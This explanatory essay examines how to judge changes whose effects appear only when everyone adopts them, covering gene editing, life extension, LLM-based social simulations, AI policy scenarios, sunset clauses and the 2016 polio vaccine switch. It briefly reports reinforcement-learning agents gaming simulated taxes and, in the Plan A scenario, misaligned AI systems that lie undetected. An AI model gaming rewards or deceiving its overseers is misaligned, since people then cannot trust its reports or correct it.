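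A gene that protects one generation from disease can also harm the next. People with one copy of the sickle-cell gene have good protection against severe malaria, while people with two copies have sickle-cell disease. If one person in a country where the gene is rare acquires a single copy, that person's children run almost no risk of the disease, because the other parent almost certainly doesn't carry the gene. If everybody acquired one copy, they would all be protected from severe malaria, but a quarter of their children would be born with sickle-cell disease. Geneticists know to avoid this, but they would have no such warning about a new variant if nobody had seen the effects of inheriting two copies.

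### Longer lives

A treatment that greatly extended life need not be heritable, but its social effects would also take generations to appear. If a drug given at 40 let people live in good health to 150, it would take 60 years to see whether the first users were reaching 100 in unusual numbers, and even that would show only the drug's effect on its users, not on society as a whole.

Longer lives would affect careers most where people keep their positions for life. If the nine justices of the United States Supreme Court serve for 25 years on average, a seat becomes vacant about every 2.8 years. If they served for 75, a seat would become vacant about every 8.3 years, and a two-term president would typically appoint one justice. People would also inherit later. Someone born to 30-year-old parents who live to 85 inherits at 55. If the parents lived to 150, the child would inherit at 120.

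Population would change slowly too. If the number of births each year stayed the same and lifespans rose from 80 to 150, the population would grow by almost 90% over 70 years. Countries might respond with term limits, new taxes on wealth or second careers. The transition could therefore last longer than a lifetime does now, and the effects after it would depend on laws not yet written.

A pilot with a thousand long-lived people would show almost none of this, because they would compete for posts that other people still left at 65. Evidence from current society is only suggestive. In a 2019 study, the economist Pierre Azoulay and his colleagues found that after 452 eminent biomedical scientists died before retiring, researchers who had not worked with them began publishing more in their fields. This makes it plausible that leaders who stayed for a century would slow the arrival of new ideas.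 But the study compares fields that lost an eminent scientist with fields that did not, in a system where everyone expects to retire. It also does not measure the possible gains, such as more experienced doctors, or voters who care about the climate in 2150 because they expect to be alive then.

Global life expectancy has more than doubled since 1900, but much of the rise came from fewer deaths among children and young adults. It is therefore a poor guide to what a society with many vigorous 120-year-olds would be like.

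### When the change alters the judges

Suppose an edit makes people calmer and less ambitious. Ask people before and after the change to rate both ways of life out of ten:

| Who judges | Life before the change | Life after the change |
|---|---|---|
| People before the change | 7 | 4 |
| People after the change | 3 | 8 |

A survey that asked people about their own lives would record a rise from 7 to 8, even though the first group would have called the change a steep loss. The second group would call it an even larger gain. Each group rates only its own life, so the survey can't show whose judgement is better.

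Elster advises judging an institution by the preferences it eventually produces. That seems a fair test of worker-owned firms, but it would justify almost any change that acts directly on preferences, including a drug that made people content with whatever they had.

Approval is evidence that a change was good only if people would have been less likely to approve of a bad one. If 90% would approve either way, their approval is no evidence that the change was good. Learning to read also changes people, and nearly everyone who learns is glad of it. But readers can still understand the case against literacy, and some have made it, including Plato in the *Phaedrus*. An edit that made people unable to take objections seriously would leave them just as satisfied, but with much less reason to be.

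The debate about moral enhancement raises this problem. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued in a 2008 article and in *Unfit for the Future* (2012) that human sympathy evolved in small groups with simple tools, whereas modern science may let a few people kill millions. They doubted that education would improve people's morals fast enough, so they called for research into biological ways of strengthening altruism and the sense of justice. In the 2008 article, they held that a safe and effective treatment should be compulsory, because those who most needed it would be least inclined to take it.

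A treatment meant to prevent anyone from releasing a deadly plague would have to work on nearly everyone. If one person in a million would release one given the chance, a country of 100 million has 100 such people, and a treatment that worked on 99% of them would leave one. A pilot might succeed with every volunteer without showing whether the treatment would work on that person. The pilot could also make the treatment look bad, since unusually trusting people might do poorly among neighbours who took advantage of them.

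John Harris, a British philosopher, objected in 2011 that making people unable to choose wrongly would destroy the freedom that gives good conduct its value. Persson and Savulescu replied that a naturally kind person is no less free than a cruel one, and that the treatment would only make more people resemble the kind one. Their reply works if the treatment changes how strongly people feel about others' suffering, but not if the treatment stops people from forming certain intentions.

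The philosopher Nicholas Agar raised a more practical worry, that strengthening one part of moral judgement could unbalance the rest. More sympathy for the person in front of you might make you less fair to strangers. Even recognising an improvement is hard, as an experiment from 2010 illustrates. The neuroscientist Molly Crockett and her colleagues gave volunteers citalopram, an antidepressant. The volunteers became less willing to approve of harming one person to save several others, and they rejected fewer unfair offers in a bargaining game. Someone who thinks people should save as many lives as possible could call the first change a moral decline, and someone who values standing up to unfairness could say the same of the second.

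Researchers have reasonable safeguards while the change is temporary. They can decide in advance what would count as success, use raters who do not know which volunteers took the drug, and question the volunteers again after it wears off. If everybody inherits the change, no unaltered people will be left to rate it. People could write down their present standards and ask their descendants to apply them, but past generations were unreliable judges too. Many Europeans in 1700 would have been appalled by a country where women voted and unbelievers held office.

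### What the substitutes can establish

Mice can produce a new generation about every three months, so a laboratory can watch 20 generations in five years. That is enough to find many heritable defects, but not human diseases that take 50 years to develop. Monkeys are more like people, but they age and reproduce much more slowly than mice. In the late 1980s, two American teams began testing whether rhesus monkeys live longer on less food. In 2009, one team reported fewer deaths from age-related causes among the monkeys that ate less. In 2012, the other reported that eating less had not made its monkeys live longer. The teams later traced much of the disagreement to differences in the monkeys' diets and in their ages when the food restriction began.

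Animal studies also help only if researchers run them carefully and heed the results. Ranisch and colleagues cite a review of more than 700 preclinical studies submitted to German ethics boards, most of which had not randomised the animals or concealed which ones had received the treatment. The Straits Times' *China fires researchers after child dies in gene-editing trial* describes a recent Shanghai trial of a non-heritable treatment. Investigators found that the scientists had failed to flag warning signs from a safety study in primates.

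Researchers can study human embryos to learn how often an editor misses its target and whether embryos develop normally for the first few days, but most countries that allow this work require it to stop by day 14. They can also learn what genes do, and have used base editing to show that a gene called NANOG is essential in early development (University of Cambridge, 2026). They cannot confirm that the particular embryo doctors want to implant was edited correctly, because checking every cell would destroy it. If a tenth of the cells lacked the edit and doctors tested five at random, all five would look correct 59% of the time. Even a complete list of an embryo's mutations would leave much uncertainty. Egli says in AZoLifeSciences' *Advanced Gene Editing Provides Essential Tool for Studying Early Human Embryonic Development* (2026) that scientists know little about how unstable DNA in early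 development affects adult health.

Natural genetic variants have much longer track records. The commission would let doctors replace a disease-causing variant only with a version that is already common and known to be harmless. Millions of people have lived full lives with that version and passed it on. This removes most of the concern about effects on grandchildren, except for the risk of accidental damage during editing. An enhancement that no human has carried would have no such record.

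Even when a genetic variant is common, the health of its natural carriers can be a poor guide to the effects of editing. About 1% of people of northern European descent have two copies of a shortened version of the gene CCR5, which protects them against most forms of HIV. He Jiankui tried to imitate this protection but produced different mutations, so the evidence from natural carriers did not apply to the twins. That evidence is also uncertain. A 2019 paper claimed that people with two shortened copies were about a fifth more likely to die early, but it was retracted within months because of an error in the genetic data. Natural carriers also live among people without the variant, so their health would not reveal a problem that arises only when everyone has it, as would happen with the sickle-cell gene.

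In 2006, the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a different kind of substitute, which examines the judges' reasoning instead of gathering data. Under their reversal test, someone who thinks raising everyone's intelligence would have bad results should ask whether lowering it would have good ones. If both changes seem bad, the person should explain why the present level is about right. If the person cannot, Bostrom and Ord suspect status quo bias, a preference for things as they are simply because they are that way.

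There can be good reasons to keep a human trait at its present level. Raising or lowering everyone's body temperature by three degrees would be bad, because the body has evolved to work at its present temperature. Someone might also accept that higher intelligence would be better but think the transition too costly or risky. To address this objection, Bostrom and Ord imagine that a poison in the water supply will slightly damage everyone's brain, and that people use a safe gene therapy to restore their intelligence to its old level. Years later the poison begins to disappear, so everyone will become cleverer than before unless they act to prevent it. Few people would want to damage their own brains to stay at the old level. Anyone who would let the rise happen can object to enhancement only because of the risks of the transition, not because higher intelligence is bad in itself.

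The test can therefore show that an objection is inconsistent, but it cannot measure those risks. The poison story assumes from the start that the therapy is safe. The test also works less well when people know far more about one direction than the other. Hardly anyone wants shorter lives, so opponents of life extension need to explain why they also oppose longer ones. But historians can describe societies in which most adults died before 70, while nobody has observed one in which most lived to 150.

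## Simulated societies and written scenarios as substitutes for trials

A programmer could simulate a society in which most people live to 150. Every agent (a simulated person or firm) can adopt the change at once, and the programmer can then run the same years again without it. Comparing the two runs gives an estimate of the effect of universal adoption, which no pilot can provide. The estimate is only as good as the agents, though, and they may not behave as real people would.

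A simulated trial usually has five steps:

1. The researchers create agents and specify what each one knows, wants and can do.
2. They write the rules of the environment, such as how employers fill vacancies or which posts a social media feed shows.
3. They adjust the agents and rules until the simulation reproduces real data, such as last year's unemployment rate.
4. They run the simulation with every agent under the new policy, and again with every agent under the old one.
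5. They repeat both runs many times, because chance plays a part in each, and compare the averages.

Thomas Schelling built one of the first simulated societies in the early 1970s. His agents moved house if too few of their neighbours belonged to their own group, and even mild preferences produced sharply divided neighbourhoods. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, point out that a model like this shows one way a pattern could arise, and that other causes might produce the same pattern. In American cities, lenders also refused to serve Black neighbourhoods, which Schelling's model did not include.

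### A simulated tax and a rule that won votes

In *The AI Economist* (2021), Zheng, Trott and colleagues used a simulation to design taxes. The simulated inhabitants gather and trade materials and build houses, and each learns by trial and error how to earn more for less work. An AI planner, which also learns by trial and error, sets income tax rates for each of ten simulated years and shares the revenue equally among the inhabitants. In a version with four inhabitants, the planner's taxes scored 12% higher on a combined measure of equality and productivity than taxes based on a well-known formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez.

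The researchers could check their method only in a simpler economy, where Saez's theory already gives the best tax, and there the planner found nearly the same rates. They also claimed that the method escapes the Lucas critique because the inhabitants adapt to every new tax. Some inhabitants even learned to game the taxes, but they all pursue goals the programmers chose and can do only what the programmers allowed. They cannot move abroad, for example. Zheng and colleagues warned against applying their results to any real economy, and a follow-up, *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), includes a similar warning.

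In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues went further and tested their AI's policy on people. Groups of four played an investment game online. In each round, one player received 10 coins and the other three received between 2 and 10 each. Everyone chose how much to put into a common fund, which grew by 60%, and a rule then divided the fund among the players. The researchers trained neural networks to play and vote like earlier human players, and an AI searched for the rule that would win the most votes from these networks. New groups of people then played under the AI's rule and a rival rule, and voted on which to keep.

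The AI's rule rewarded players for the share of their own coins they contributed, but returned almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half. It won 66% of votes against equal division and 61% against a rule that paid players in proportion to the number of coins they contributed. It won only 54.5% against a third rule, which also rewarded the share contributed but had no penalty for low contributions, and neither the AI's rule nor this third rule had a clear lead in the most unequal groups.

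The researchers also had an AI design a rule using simulated players who maximised their own earnings. When real players compared the two AI rules, 57% preferred the one based on imitating people. In unequal groups, the rule based on maximisers paid mostly the three poorer players. The richest player soon stopped contributing, which left the poorer ones worse off too. Zheng and colleagues' simulated taxpayers were also simple maximisers, so the taxes designed with them might disappoint real people in a similar way.

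Each group of four was a complete society under one rule, so these votes do reflect universal adoption, but only over about half an hour. Koster and colleagues say their results do not support letting AI systems make policy without human intervention.

### A thousand interviews and a billion agents

Researchers can now use language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to create simulated agents. Instead of writing rules for a simulated voter, they can describe a voter to the model and ask what that person would do.

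Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, did this with 1,052 real Americans. An AI interviewer talked to each of them for about two hours, and they also answered surveys, played economic games for money and took part in five experiments. In the latest version of the work, the researchers asked Claude Opus 5.5 to answer as each person would, without showing it that person's answers to the questions they were testing. For the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American life and attitudes, the results were:

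| Source of the answer | Matches what the person said |
|---|---|
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Simulation that knows only age, race and similar facts | 60.4% |
| Simulation that has read the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation that has read the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

People often quote a figure from *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), which reports that an earlier version of the simulations matched people's answers 85% as well as the people matched their own when asked again. This is less impressive than it sounds, because giving everyone the most common answer would score about 75% on the same scale in the new data.

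The simulations did worse when money was at stake. On a scale from 0 to 1, their choices in the economic games were off by 0.29 on average, even with interviews and surveys to draw on. That is slightly more than the 0.28 error from predicting the average choice for everyone. The simulated players also behaved more like textbook earnings maximisers than the real ones. This is a serious weakness in a tool for judging policies, because many policies work by changing what people gain or lose.

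In the experiments, the best-informed simulations' predictions distinguished large effects from small ones well, but were typically about five times too large. Five experiments are too few to show how well such simulations would work elsewhere.

Other researchers have built much larger societies. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes AgentSociety, which has more than 10,000 agents, and OASIS, which can run up to a million, partly because many of their actions do not use a language model. Researchers have used AgentSociety to study a universal basic income and the effects of hurricanes, according to *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (2025). *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025) simulates how opinions spread through a network of a billion agents.

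Simulating more agents reduces random error but does not correct a bias that all the agents share. If researchers put a yes-or-no question to 1,000 independent agents, chance typically shifts the result by about 1.6 percentage points. With a billion agents, it hardly shifts the result at all. But if the underlying model makes every agent 5 points too likely to say yes, that error stays at 5 points however many agents there are.

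Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, used OASIS to look for ways to get people to engage with reliable news. They gave 13,835 simulated Twitter users different feeds of 40 posts. With an ordinary feed, about 1% of the users' likes, comments and other actions involved news. Adding two news posts raised this to 8%, and moving those posts near the top raised it to 41%.

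A field study with real people had found that adding news to feeds has an effect in the same direction, although it measured how much news people watched. Li and colleagues had no such comparison for moving posts to the top, which had by far the largest effect. People might respond to this much less than the agents did, because each agent took in its whole feed at once and language models often favour items near the start of a list.

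The study was also closer to a simulated pilot than to a simulated society. The feeds came from a fixed collection of real posts, so the agents hardly affected one another. If a platform moved news to the top of everyone's feed, publishers would probably start writing whatever did best there, but the simulation had no publishers who could respond.

### Checking a simulator against the past

Suppose two modellers simulate the town with 200 job seekers and 100 vacancies. One assumes the number of vacancies is fixed, and the other assumes employers open one more post for every ten seekers coached. Both models fit the town's records perfectly, because nobody has been coached yet and both predict 100 jobs without coaching. If everyone is coached, the first model predicts 100 jobs and the second predicts 120. A pilot with 20 seekers would hardly help the modellers choose, since their predictions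 for it differ by only two jobs.

People can check a simulator only against conditions that have already occurred, and a global transformation creates new ones. Climate models have this problem too, but the same physics applies in a geoengineered world, while people may behave differently under new rules.

Language models seem to offer a way around this, because they can respond to situations that no survey has covered. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) describes a large test in which GPT-4 predicted the results of survey experiments. Its predictions correlated at 0.85 with the real effects, where 1 would be perfect, and did about as well on unpublished studies it could not have read. They were much less accurate for field experiments and for differences between groups of people. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic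 Research* (2026) reports that later work by the same team found the predicted effects to be systematically too large. It recommends using such predictions only for rough magnitudes, for example to choose which ideas to test on people.

*Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports more success with field experiments. Its system predicted the results of 276 of them with 78% accuracy, though it was less accurate on those about ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. The experiments came from well-known economics papers, so some of the results may have been in the model's training data.

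Training a model on surveys can make it better at familiar questions without helping as much with new ones. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) compares a specialised model with two general-purpose Claude models. All three put about 6% of answers in the wrong category on the kinds of opinion questions the specialised model had trained on. On new questions, the specialised model misplaced 4.7%, while the Claude models misplaced 3.7% and 3.3%.

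A more basic limitation is that most of these experiments measured something close to the local effect, so a simulator could predict them all correctly and still be wrong about universal adoption. For example, the two models of the town would make almost the same prediction about one coached job seeker.

Saturation designs offer a harder test. Modellers could check whether a simulator predicts that job placement in France harmed graduates who were not offered it, or that cash transfers in Kenya helped households that received nothing. But both studies may be in a language model's training data. Larooij and Törnberg warn that these models can reproduce historical events from that data instead of deriving them from the agents' behaviour. If a simulated Europe had a debt crisis in 2010, it would therefore be weak evidence that the simulator simulates currency unions accurately. Researchers could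 train a model only on texts from before 1999 and ask it about the euro, but history contains few changes of that size to test it on.

### Agents who are too alike

Language models tend to simulate people as too similar to one another. When Park and colleagues gave their simulations only demographic facts, the simulated answers had 70% of the spread of the real ones. Interview and survey data raised this to 87%. That may be close enough to predict an average, but the missing variation can ruin a prediction about a convention.

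The American sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 how much such differences can matter. Suppose each of 100 people will adopt a new convention once the number of adopters reaches that person's threshold, and the thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 adopts first, which brings in the person with threshold 1, and so on until all 100 have adopted. If a simulator gets the average threshold right but gives the thresholds only 87% of their real spread, the lowest threshold is above 6. The simulation then wrongly predicts that nobody will adopt, because nobody in it is willing to go first.

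Agents can also follow each other too readily. Larooij and Törnberg report that OASIS agents were more easily swayed than people by seeing that a comment already had a like or a dislike. Such errors can occur even when the overall result is realistic. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) found that agents could match the level of cooperation in groups of people without deciding as individual people do. Such agents could respond quite differently from people to a new incentive.

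A simulated experiment may also change more than the researcher intended. Suppose a simulated shopper hears an assistant praise a book in one run and criticise it in another. The language model may simulate a richer or more religious shopper in one run than in the other, in which case the researcher is comparing different people. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) therefore treats such experiments as observational studies and adjusts for the characteristics that simulated users report.

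Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, object that many simulations focus on conversation and neglect the environment. People can behave very differently when prices, voting rules or methods of enforcement change, and a simulation that omits these may be unable to represent a policy that alters them. Li and Tao also complain that researchers often judge simulations by how plausible they look and then use them to compare policies.

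Policymakers may make the same mistake. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025) describes how emergency planners at one institution came to trust a simulation in ordinary situations they could check, then extended that trust to new ones. This is reasonable if the new situations work like the old ones, but simulating a normal evacuation well is very little evidence that a simulator can predict the effects of a world currency.

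### One AI as planner, simulator and judge

In some of the studies that Larooij and Törnberg reviewed, language models judged whether simulated people were realistic. An AI planner could go further by writing a plan, simulating it and assessing the results. A single system, or several with similar training, may make the same mistakes at all three stages.

Suppose a committee thinks a plan is equally likely to be good or bad, and an AI reviewer approves 90% of good plans and 30% of bad ones. One approval raises the chance that the plan is good to 75%. Approvals from three such reviewers whose mistakes are unrelated raise it to 96%. But if the second and third always repeat the first one's verdict, it stays at 75%. If they both repeat it on the same half of plans and judge independently on the rest, it rises to about 83%.

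Mistakes shared between simulators do more harm when a planner searches through many plans. If a planner simulates 1,000 plans that would all achieve nothing, and the simulator's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best-looking plan will typically appear to bring a gain of about 16 points. A second simulator would probably expose the mistake if its errors were unrelated to the first's, but would repeat it if they were the same. Zheng and colleagues' planner compared billions of tax designs, so a real planner of that kind would have many chances to choose a design that looks good because of the simulator's mistakes.

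The committee could measure the overlap by giving all its AI reviewers plans with known faults and checking whether they miss the same ones. It could also consult human specialists and use models with only a few equations. Both make mistakes too, but probably different ones.

### Stories that have to say what happens next

A written scenario needs no data or software. In October 2025, the AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* proposed scenarios as a test for plans about advanced AI. The group, which had earlier published the forecast *AI 2027*, thinks anyone who recommends a policy should try to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better. The writer keeps asking what happens next, and whether each government and company in the story is acting in its own best interests. A policy that fails in every such story probably has a serious flaw.

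The group found a missing step in one of its stories this way. It wanted the United States and China to agree in the story to pause AI development, but realised that the two countries would struggle to verify a pause because much of the necessary technology did not exist. The writers added a crash programme to develop that technology, which also changed what they thought governments should do now.

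Scenarios can also reveal bad incentives. A proposal for an international agreement may depend on the unstated assumption that countries will keep to it, but a writer who follows each country's interests has to explain why none of them tries to avoid its obligations. One reader objected that leaders often act on pride or whim, citing Donald Trump's tariffs. The AI Futures Project allows for such behaviour but wants the writer to give a reason for it.

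In 2026 the group published Plan A, a hopeful scenario that runs to 2040. In it, governments agree to slow AI development and almost stop it around 2035, when AI matches top human experts at nearly all tasks. Companies have to share their algorithms, which gives them less reason to race. By 2040, people hand control to AI systems that they are fairly sure are aligned with human interests.

Because Plan A gives dates and details, critics can say exactly where they think it goes wrong. People in the story make deals with misaligned AI systems in 2035, but until 2037 they have no reliable way to tell whether an AI is lying. Countries also limit how many robots they build, though it is hard to see what formula for dividing the total would satisfy both the United States and China. Tom Davidson, who studies the risks of rapid AI progress, worries that if computing power keeps growing during the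 slowdown and the agreement then collapses, the race to superintelligence could be faster and more dangerous than if nobody had signed it. Researchers might have learned enough by then to make the race safer, though.

The scenario cannot settle that dispute, because it does not show how likely the agreement is to collapse or how much researchers would learn first. It follows a single path, and if a path has 20 steps, each 90% likely once the earlier ones have happened, the whole path has only a 12% chance of coming true. Adding details lowers that chance but can make the story more convincing, because people tend to overestimate the chance of events they can easily picture. The AI Futures Project acknowledges this risk and recommends choosing policies that would also work in many other plausible futures.

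In a war game, different people play the rival sides, so the author of a plan does not also decide how its opponents respond. In Millennium Challenge, a large American military exercise in 2002, the retired general Paul Van Riper commanded the enemy. He sent orders by motorcycle courier to avoid electronic surveillance, then sank 16 American warships in a simulated surprise attack. The organisers refloated the ships and restricted what he could do for the rest of the exercise.

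Van Riper found a weakness that the planners had missed, but a game cannot show how likely a real enemy would be to exploit it. Even if a game were repeated and six runs out of ten ended in war, the real chance of war could be far from 60%, because the organisers chose the starting point and the people playing presidents did not risk losing real cities.

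## Adopting everywhere in stages, for a limited time or with a way back

People can also test a change by adopting it everywhere, rather than through war games and simulations, which leave the real world as it was. They can then observe a world in which everyone has adopted the change, although they have to judge it against earlier years. If the result is bad, everyone suffers, and how much depends mostly on how soon they notice the harm and what they lose by going back.

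### What a way back is worth

Suppose a change is equally likely to bring a gain of 100 or a loss of 200. If nobody can undo it, adopting it is worth −50 on average, so people should decline. If they can undo a bad result after losing only 20, adopting it is worth +40.

| Choice | If the change is good | If the change is bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never adopt | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Adopt for good | +100 | −200 | −50 |
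| Adopt, and go back if it is bad | +100 | −20 | +40 |
| Wait for a free study that gives the answer | +100 | 0 | +50 |

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher applied this reasoning to the development of wild land. If a government leaves a valley alone this year, it can still build a dam there next year, but it can't restore the valley after flooding it. If the government may learn something useful in the meantime, leaving the valley alone has an extra value, now usually called option value. This holds even for people who do not mind risk.

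Arrow and Fisher's argument favours waiting only if information arrives during the wait, as it does in the last row of the table. People learn much less by waiting when a change's effects appear only once everyone adopts it. The economist Myrick Freeman pointed out in 1984 that if the benefits of development can be learned only by developing, the same reasoning may favour going ahead. For a world currency or a new convention, keeping the ability to reverse the change is usually more valuable than waiting.

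The value of +40 is also correct only if people always recognise a bad result and undo it. If they do both with probability q, adoption is worth −50 + 90q, which is above zero only if q is more than about 56%. With an 80% chance of recognising the problem and a 70% chance of then undoing it, q is 56% and adoption is worth almost nothing. People may also give up on a good change because the transition is unpleasant. If they did so a quarter of the time, the value would fall from 40 to 25.

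### When harm becomes clear too late

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described the main difficulty. While a technology is new, people can easily change it but cannot foresee its harms. By the time the harms are clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. A city could have restricted cars quite easily in 1910. By 1960, its residents understood what traffic did to the air, but many of them lived in suburbs they could not leave without a car.

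In the example above, suppose going back costs 20 after one year and twice as much with each further year:

| Years until people recognise a bad result | Loss if the change is bad | Average value of adopting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | +40 |
| 2 | 40 | +30 |
| 3 | 80 | +10 |
| 4 | 160 | −30 |
| 5 | 200 | −50 |

In the fifth year, going back would cost 320 and staying would cost 200. People would then sensibly keep a change they knew was bad, so its survival would not show that it had worked.

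Collingridge doubted that better forecasts would solve the problem. He advised people to prefer decisions they could correct cheaply and to keep alternatives available. Keeping alternatives available costs money, because somebody has to maintain the old factories or skills while hardly anyone uses them. But if it kept the loss at 20 for four years, the average value of adoption would rise from −30 to +40, so it would be worth paying up to 70 to do it.

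### World IPv6 Day

Some internet companies ran a cheap global trial of this kind in 2011. Every device on the internet needs a numerical address, and the older system, IPv4, has only about 4.3 billion. The central supply of unused addresses ran out that February. A newer system, IPv6, has more addresses than anyone is likely to need, but website operators hesitated to offer it.

Roughly one user in 2,000 had faulty equipment or settings. If a website offered both IPv4 and IPv6, that user's computer might try IPv6, fail, and wait a long time before falling back on IPv4. If a website with 500 million users had switched on IPv6 first, it could have become slow or unreachable for 250,000 of them. They would have seen that other websites still worked and blamed the one that did not. If all the big websites switched on IPv6 together, these users would be more likely to look for a fault in their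 own connection, and no company would lose them to a rival.

For 24 hours on 8 June 2011, more than 400 organisations, including Google, Facebook and Yahoo, listed IPv6 addresses alongside their existing IPv4 addresses in the directory that tells computers where to find a website. The Internet Society, a non-profit, coordinated them. Engineers measured how many people connected through each system, how long connections took and how often they failed.

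Hardly anything went wrong during the trial. Facebook reported that more than a million people had reached its site over IPv6, and it left IPv6 on for its developers' website. Most participants switched IPv6 off as planned, but many turned it on permanently on 6 June 2012. By 2025 nearly half of Google's users were connecting over IPv6.

The trial was easy to run because the companies could end it by removing an entry from a directory. Problems would also have appeared within seconds, and engineers could compare the day with the days before and after. Sweden could not have tried driving on the right for a day as easily, because changing back would have meant repeating the upheaval.

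World IPv6 Day tested only adding IPv6 alongside IPv4. Nobody turned IPv4 off, and well under 1% of users had working IPv6 connections at the time. The trial could show that offering both was safe, but not how the internet would work without IPv4.

### Laws with an end date

Governments can put a time limit on a trial by adding a sunset clause, which makes a law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. This changes what happens when legislators can't agree. Suppose it takes 51 votes to pass a bill, and 45 members want to keep a law, 45 want to end it and 10 are absent. Neither side can pass a bill, so an ordinary law would stay in force but one with a sunset clause would lapse.

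Britain tried such a change on the whole country from 1968 to 1971, when it kept its clocks an hour ahead of Greenwich Mean Time all year. Road injuries rose in the darker mornings but fell by more in the lighter evenings. Police had begun breath-testing drivers in 1967, so it was hard to say how much the clocks had contributed, which is Popper's problem of tracing results to their causes. The time limit still worked, as Parliament voted by 366 to 81 to end the experiment.

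Many temporary measures last much longer than planned. Robert Peel's government brought back Britain's income tax in 1842 for three years, and Parliament has kept it ever since, although it still formally renews the tax every year. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Congress passed the Patriot Act and set 16 of its surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent.

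Such measures persist partly because they create their own supporters. An agency hires staff to run a programme, and firms plan around a tax break. The staff and firms know what they would lose if the measure ended, whereas those who would gain often don't know that they would. Politicians also risk blame for ending a measure. One who lets a security law lapse may be held responsible for the next attack, but hardly anyone will notice if the law was useless and nothing happens. A measure may also deserve to last, so renewal alone does not prove that the sunset clause failed.

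If people believe a sunset clause will take effect, the Lucas critique applies, since few firms would build a factory to take advantage of a two-year law. If nobody believes the law will end, people will behave more as they would under a permanent one, but then the trial probably can no longer be reversed. Sunset clauses are therefore most informative about changes that people respond to quickly and without long commitments.

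### Stages that everyone enters together

Countries can also adopt a change a little at a time. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required rich countries to freeze their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals and then halve it over about a decade. The treaty could take effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it, so no country had to cut alone. It also required governments to review the evidence at least every four years. Manufacturers found substitutes faster than many people had expected, and in 1990 governments agreed to phase the chemicals out completely.

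Governments used the early cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals to test whether industry could cope, and they could have relaxed the later cuts if it had not. The early cuts could not show whether the ozone layer would recover, because these chemicals stay in the air for decades.

The method works when a small universal change has similar effects to a large one. It works badly when the early stages do harm, as an AI treaty would if it left out one major power. A reformer who stages a change should therefore ask whether to divide it by amount, as the Montreal Protocol did, or by place. The largest vaccine withdrawal in history shows how hard that choice can be.

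### Why 155 countries changed vaccines together

The oral polio vaccine contains live but weakened virus. It is cheap and has helped reduce polio cases worldwide by more than 99.9% since 1988. In rare cases, though, the virus paralyses a vaccinated child. Where few children are immune, the virus can also pass between them and mutate until it spreads and paralyses as wild polio does. Only the injected vaccine, which is made from killed virus, carries neither risk. It protects recipients from paralysis but does less to stop the virus from spreading.

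Until 2016 the usual oral vaccine contained all three types of poliovirus, even though the last known case of wild type 2 polio had occurred in 1999. According to the World Health Organization's *Report of the SAGE Polio Working Group Meeting* (2015), the type 2 component was still directly paralysing an estimated 100 to 200 people a year. Outbreaks that began with the vaccine had caused another 684 known cases since 1999. The Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI), a partnership that includes WHO and UNICEF, therefore planned to replace the vaccine with one containing only types 1 and 3.

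A country that switched vaccines on its own would have faced interference from countries still using the old one. Travellers could have brought in type 2 virus from those countries, and newborns would have had little resistance to it. Ramirez Gonzalez, Farrell and colleagues (2017), in *Implementing the Synchronized Global Switch from Trivalent to Bivalent Oral Polio Vaccines*, explain that the organisers saw a short, synchronised withdrawal as the best way to reduce this risk. The organisers chose a season when polio spreads least in tropical countries and allowed a two-week window, from 17 April to 1 May 2016, because a single date for the whole world would have been too rigid.

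The organisers set five readiness criteria:

- Every country would add at least one dose of the injected vaccine to its routine programme.
- Every country would have a licensed oral vaccine against types 1 and 3.
- Health workers would be able to detect and respond to type 2 outbreaks, with an emergency stockpile of type 2 vaccine.
- Laboratories and factories would complete the first phase of securing or destroying their type 2 virus.
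- Experts would confirm that wild type 2 polio had gone.

No persistent outbreak of vaccine-derived type 2 virus could be under way either. "Persistent" meant continuing for more than six months after detection.

In September 2015, WHO's advisers unanimously recommended going ahead, although countries had not fully met all the criteria. They thought delay was riskier, because another year of the old vaccine would paralyse 100 to 200 more people and the programme's unusually strong capacity to respond to outbreaks would begin to decline. They also had some evidence that the programme could stop outbreaks, since it had ended 11 of the previous 12 outside Nigeria and Pakistan in less than six months.

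But those successes came while children elsewhere were still receiving type 2 vaccine. After the switch, each new group of babies would make it easier for an escaped virus to spread, so the earlier record was a poor guide to what would happen.

### The early verdict of success

The switch was very well coordinated. All 155 countries and territories that had used the old vaccine reported stopping by 12 May 2016, and Ramirez Gonzalez and colleagues called the withdrawal an "unprecedented and successful public health achievement".

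The first health results looked good too. In *Study shows “the switch” was a success*, Roland Sutter, who then worked on polio at the World Health Organization, described an analysis of stool and sewage samples from 112 countries. Type 2 virus from the vaccine disappeared quickly from most places in the first 15 months after the switch. Sutter concluded that the switch had achieved its goal, but noted that outbreaks in the Horn of Africa, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Nigeria were proving very hard to end.

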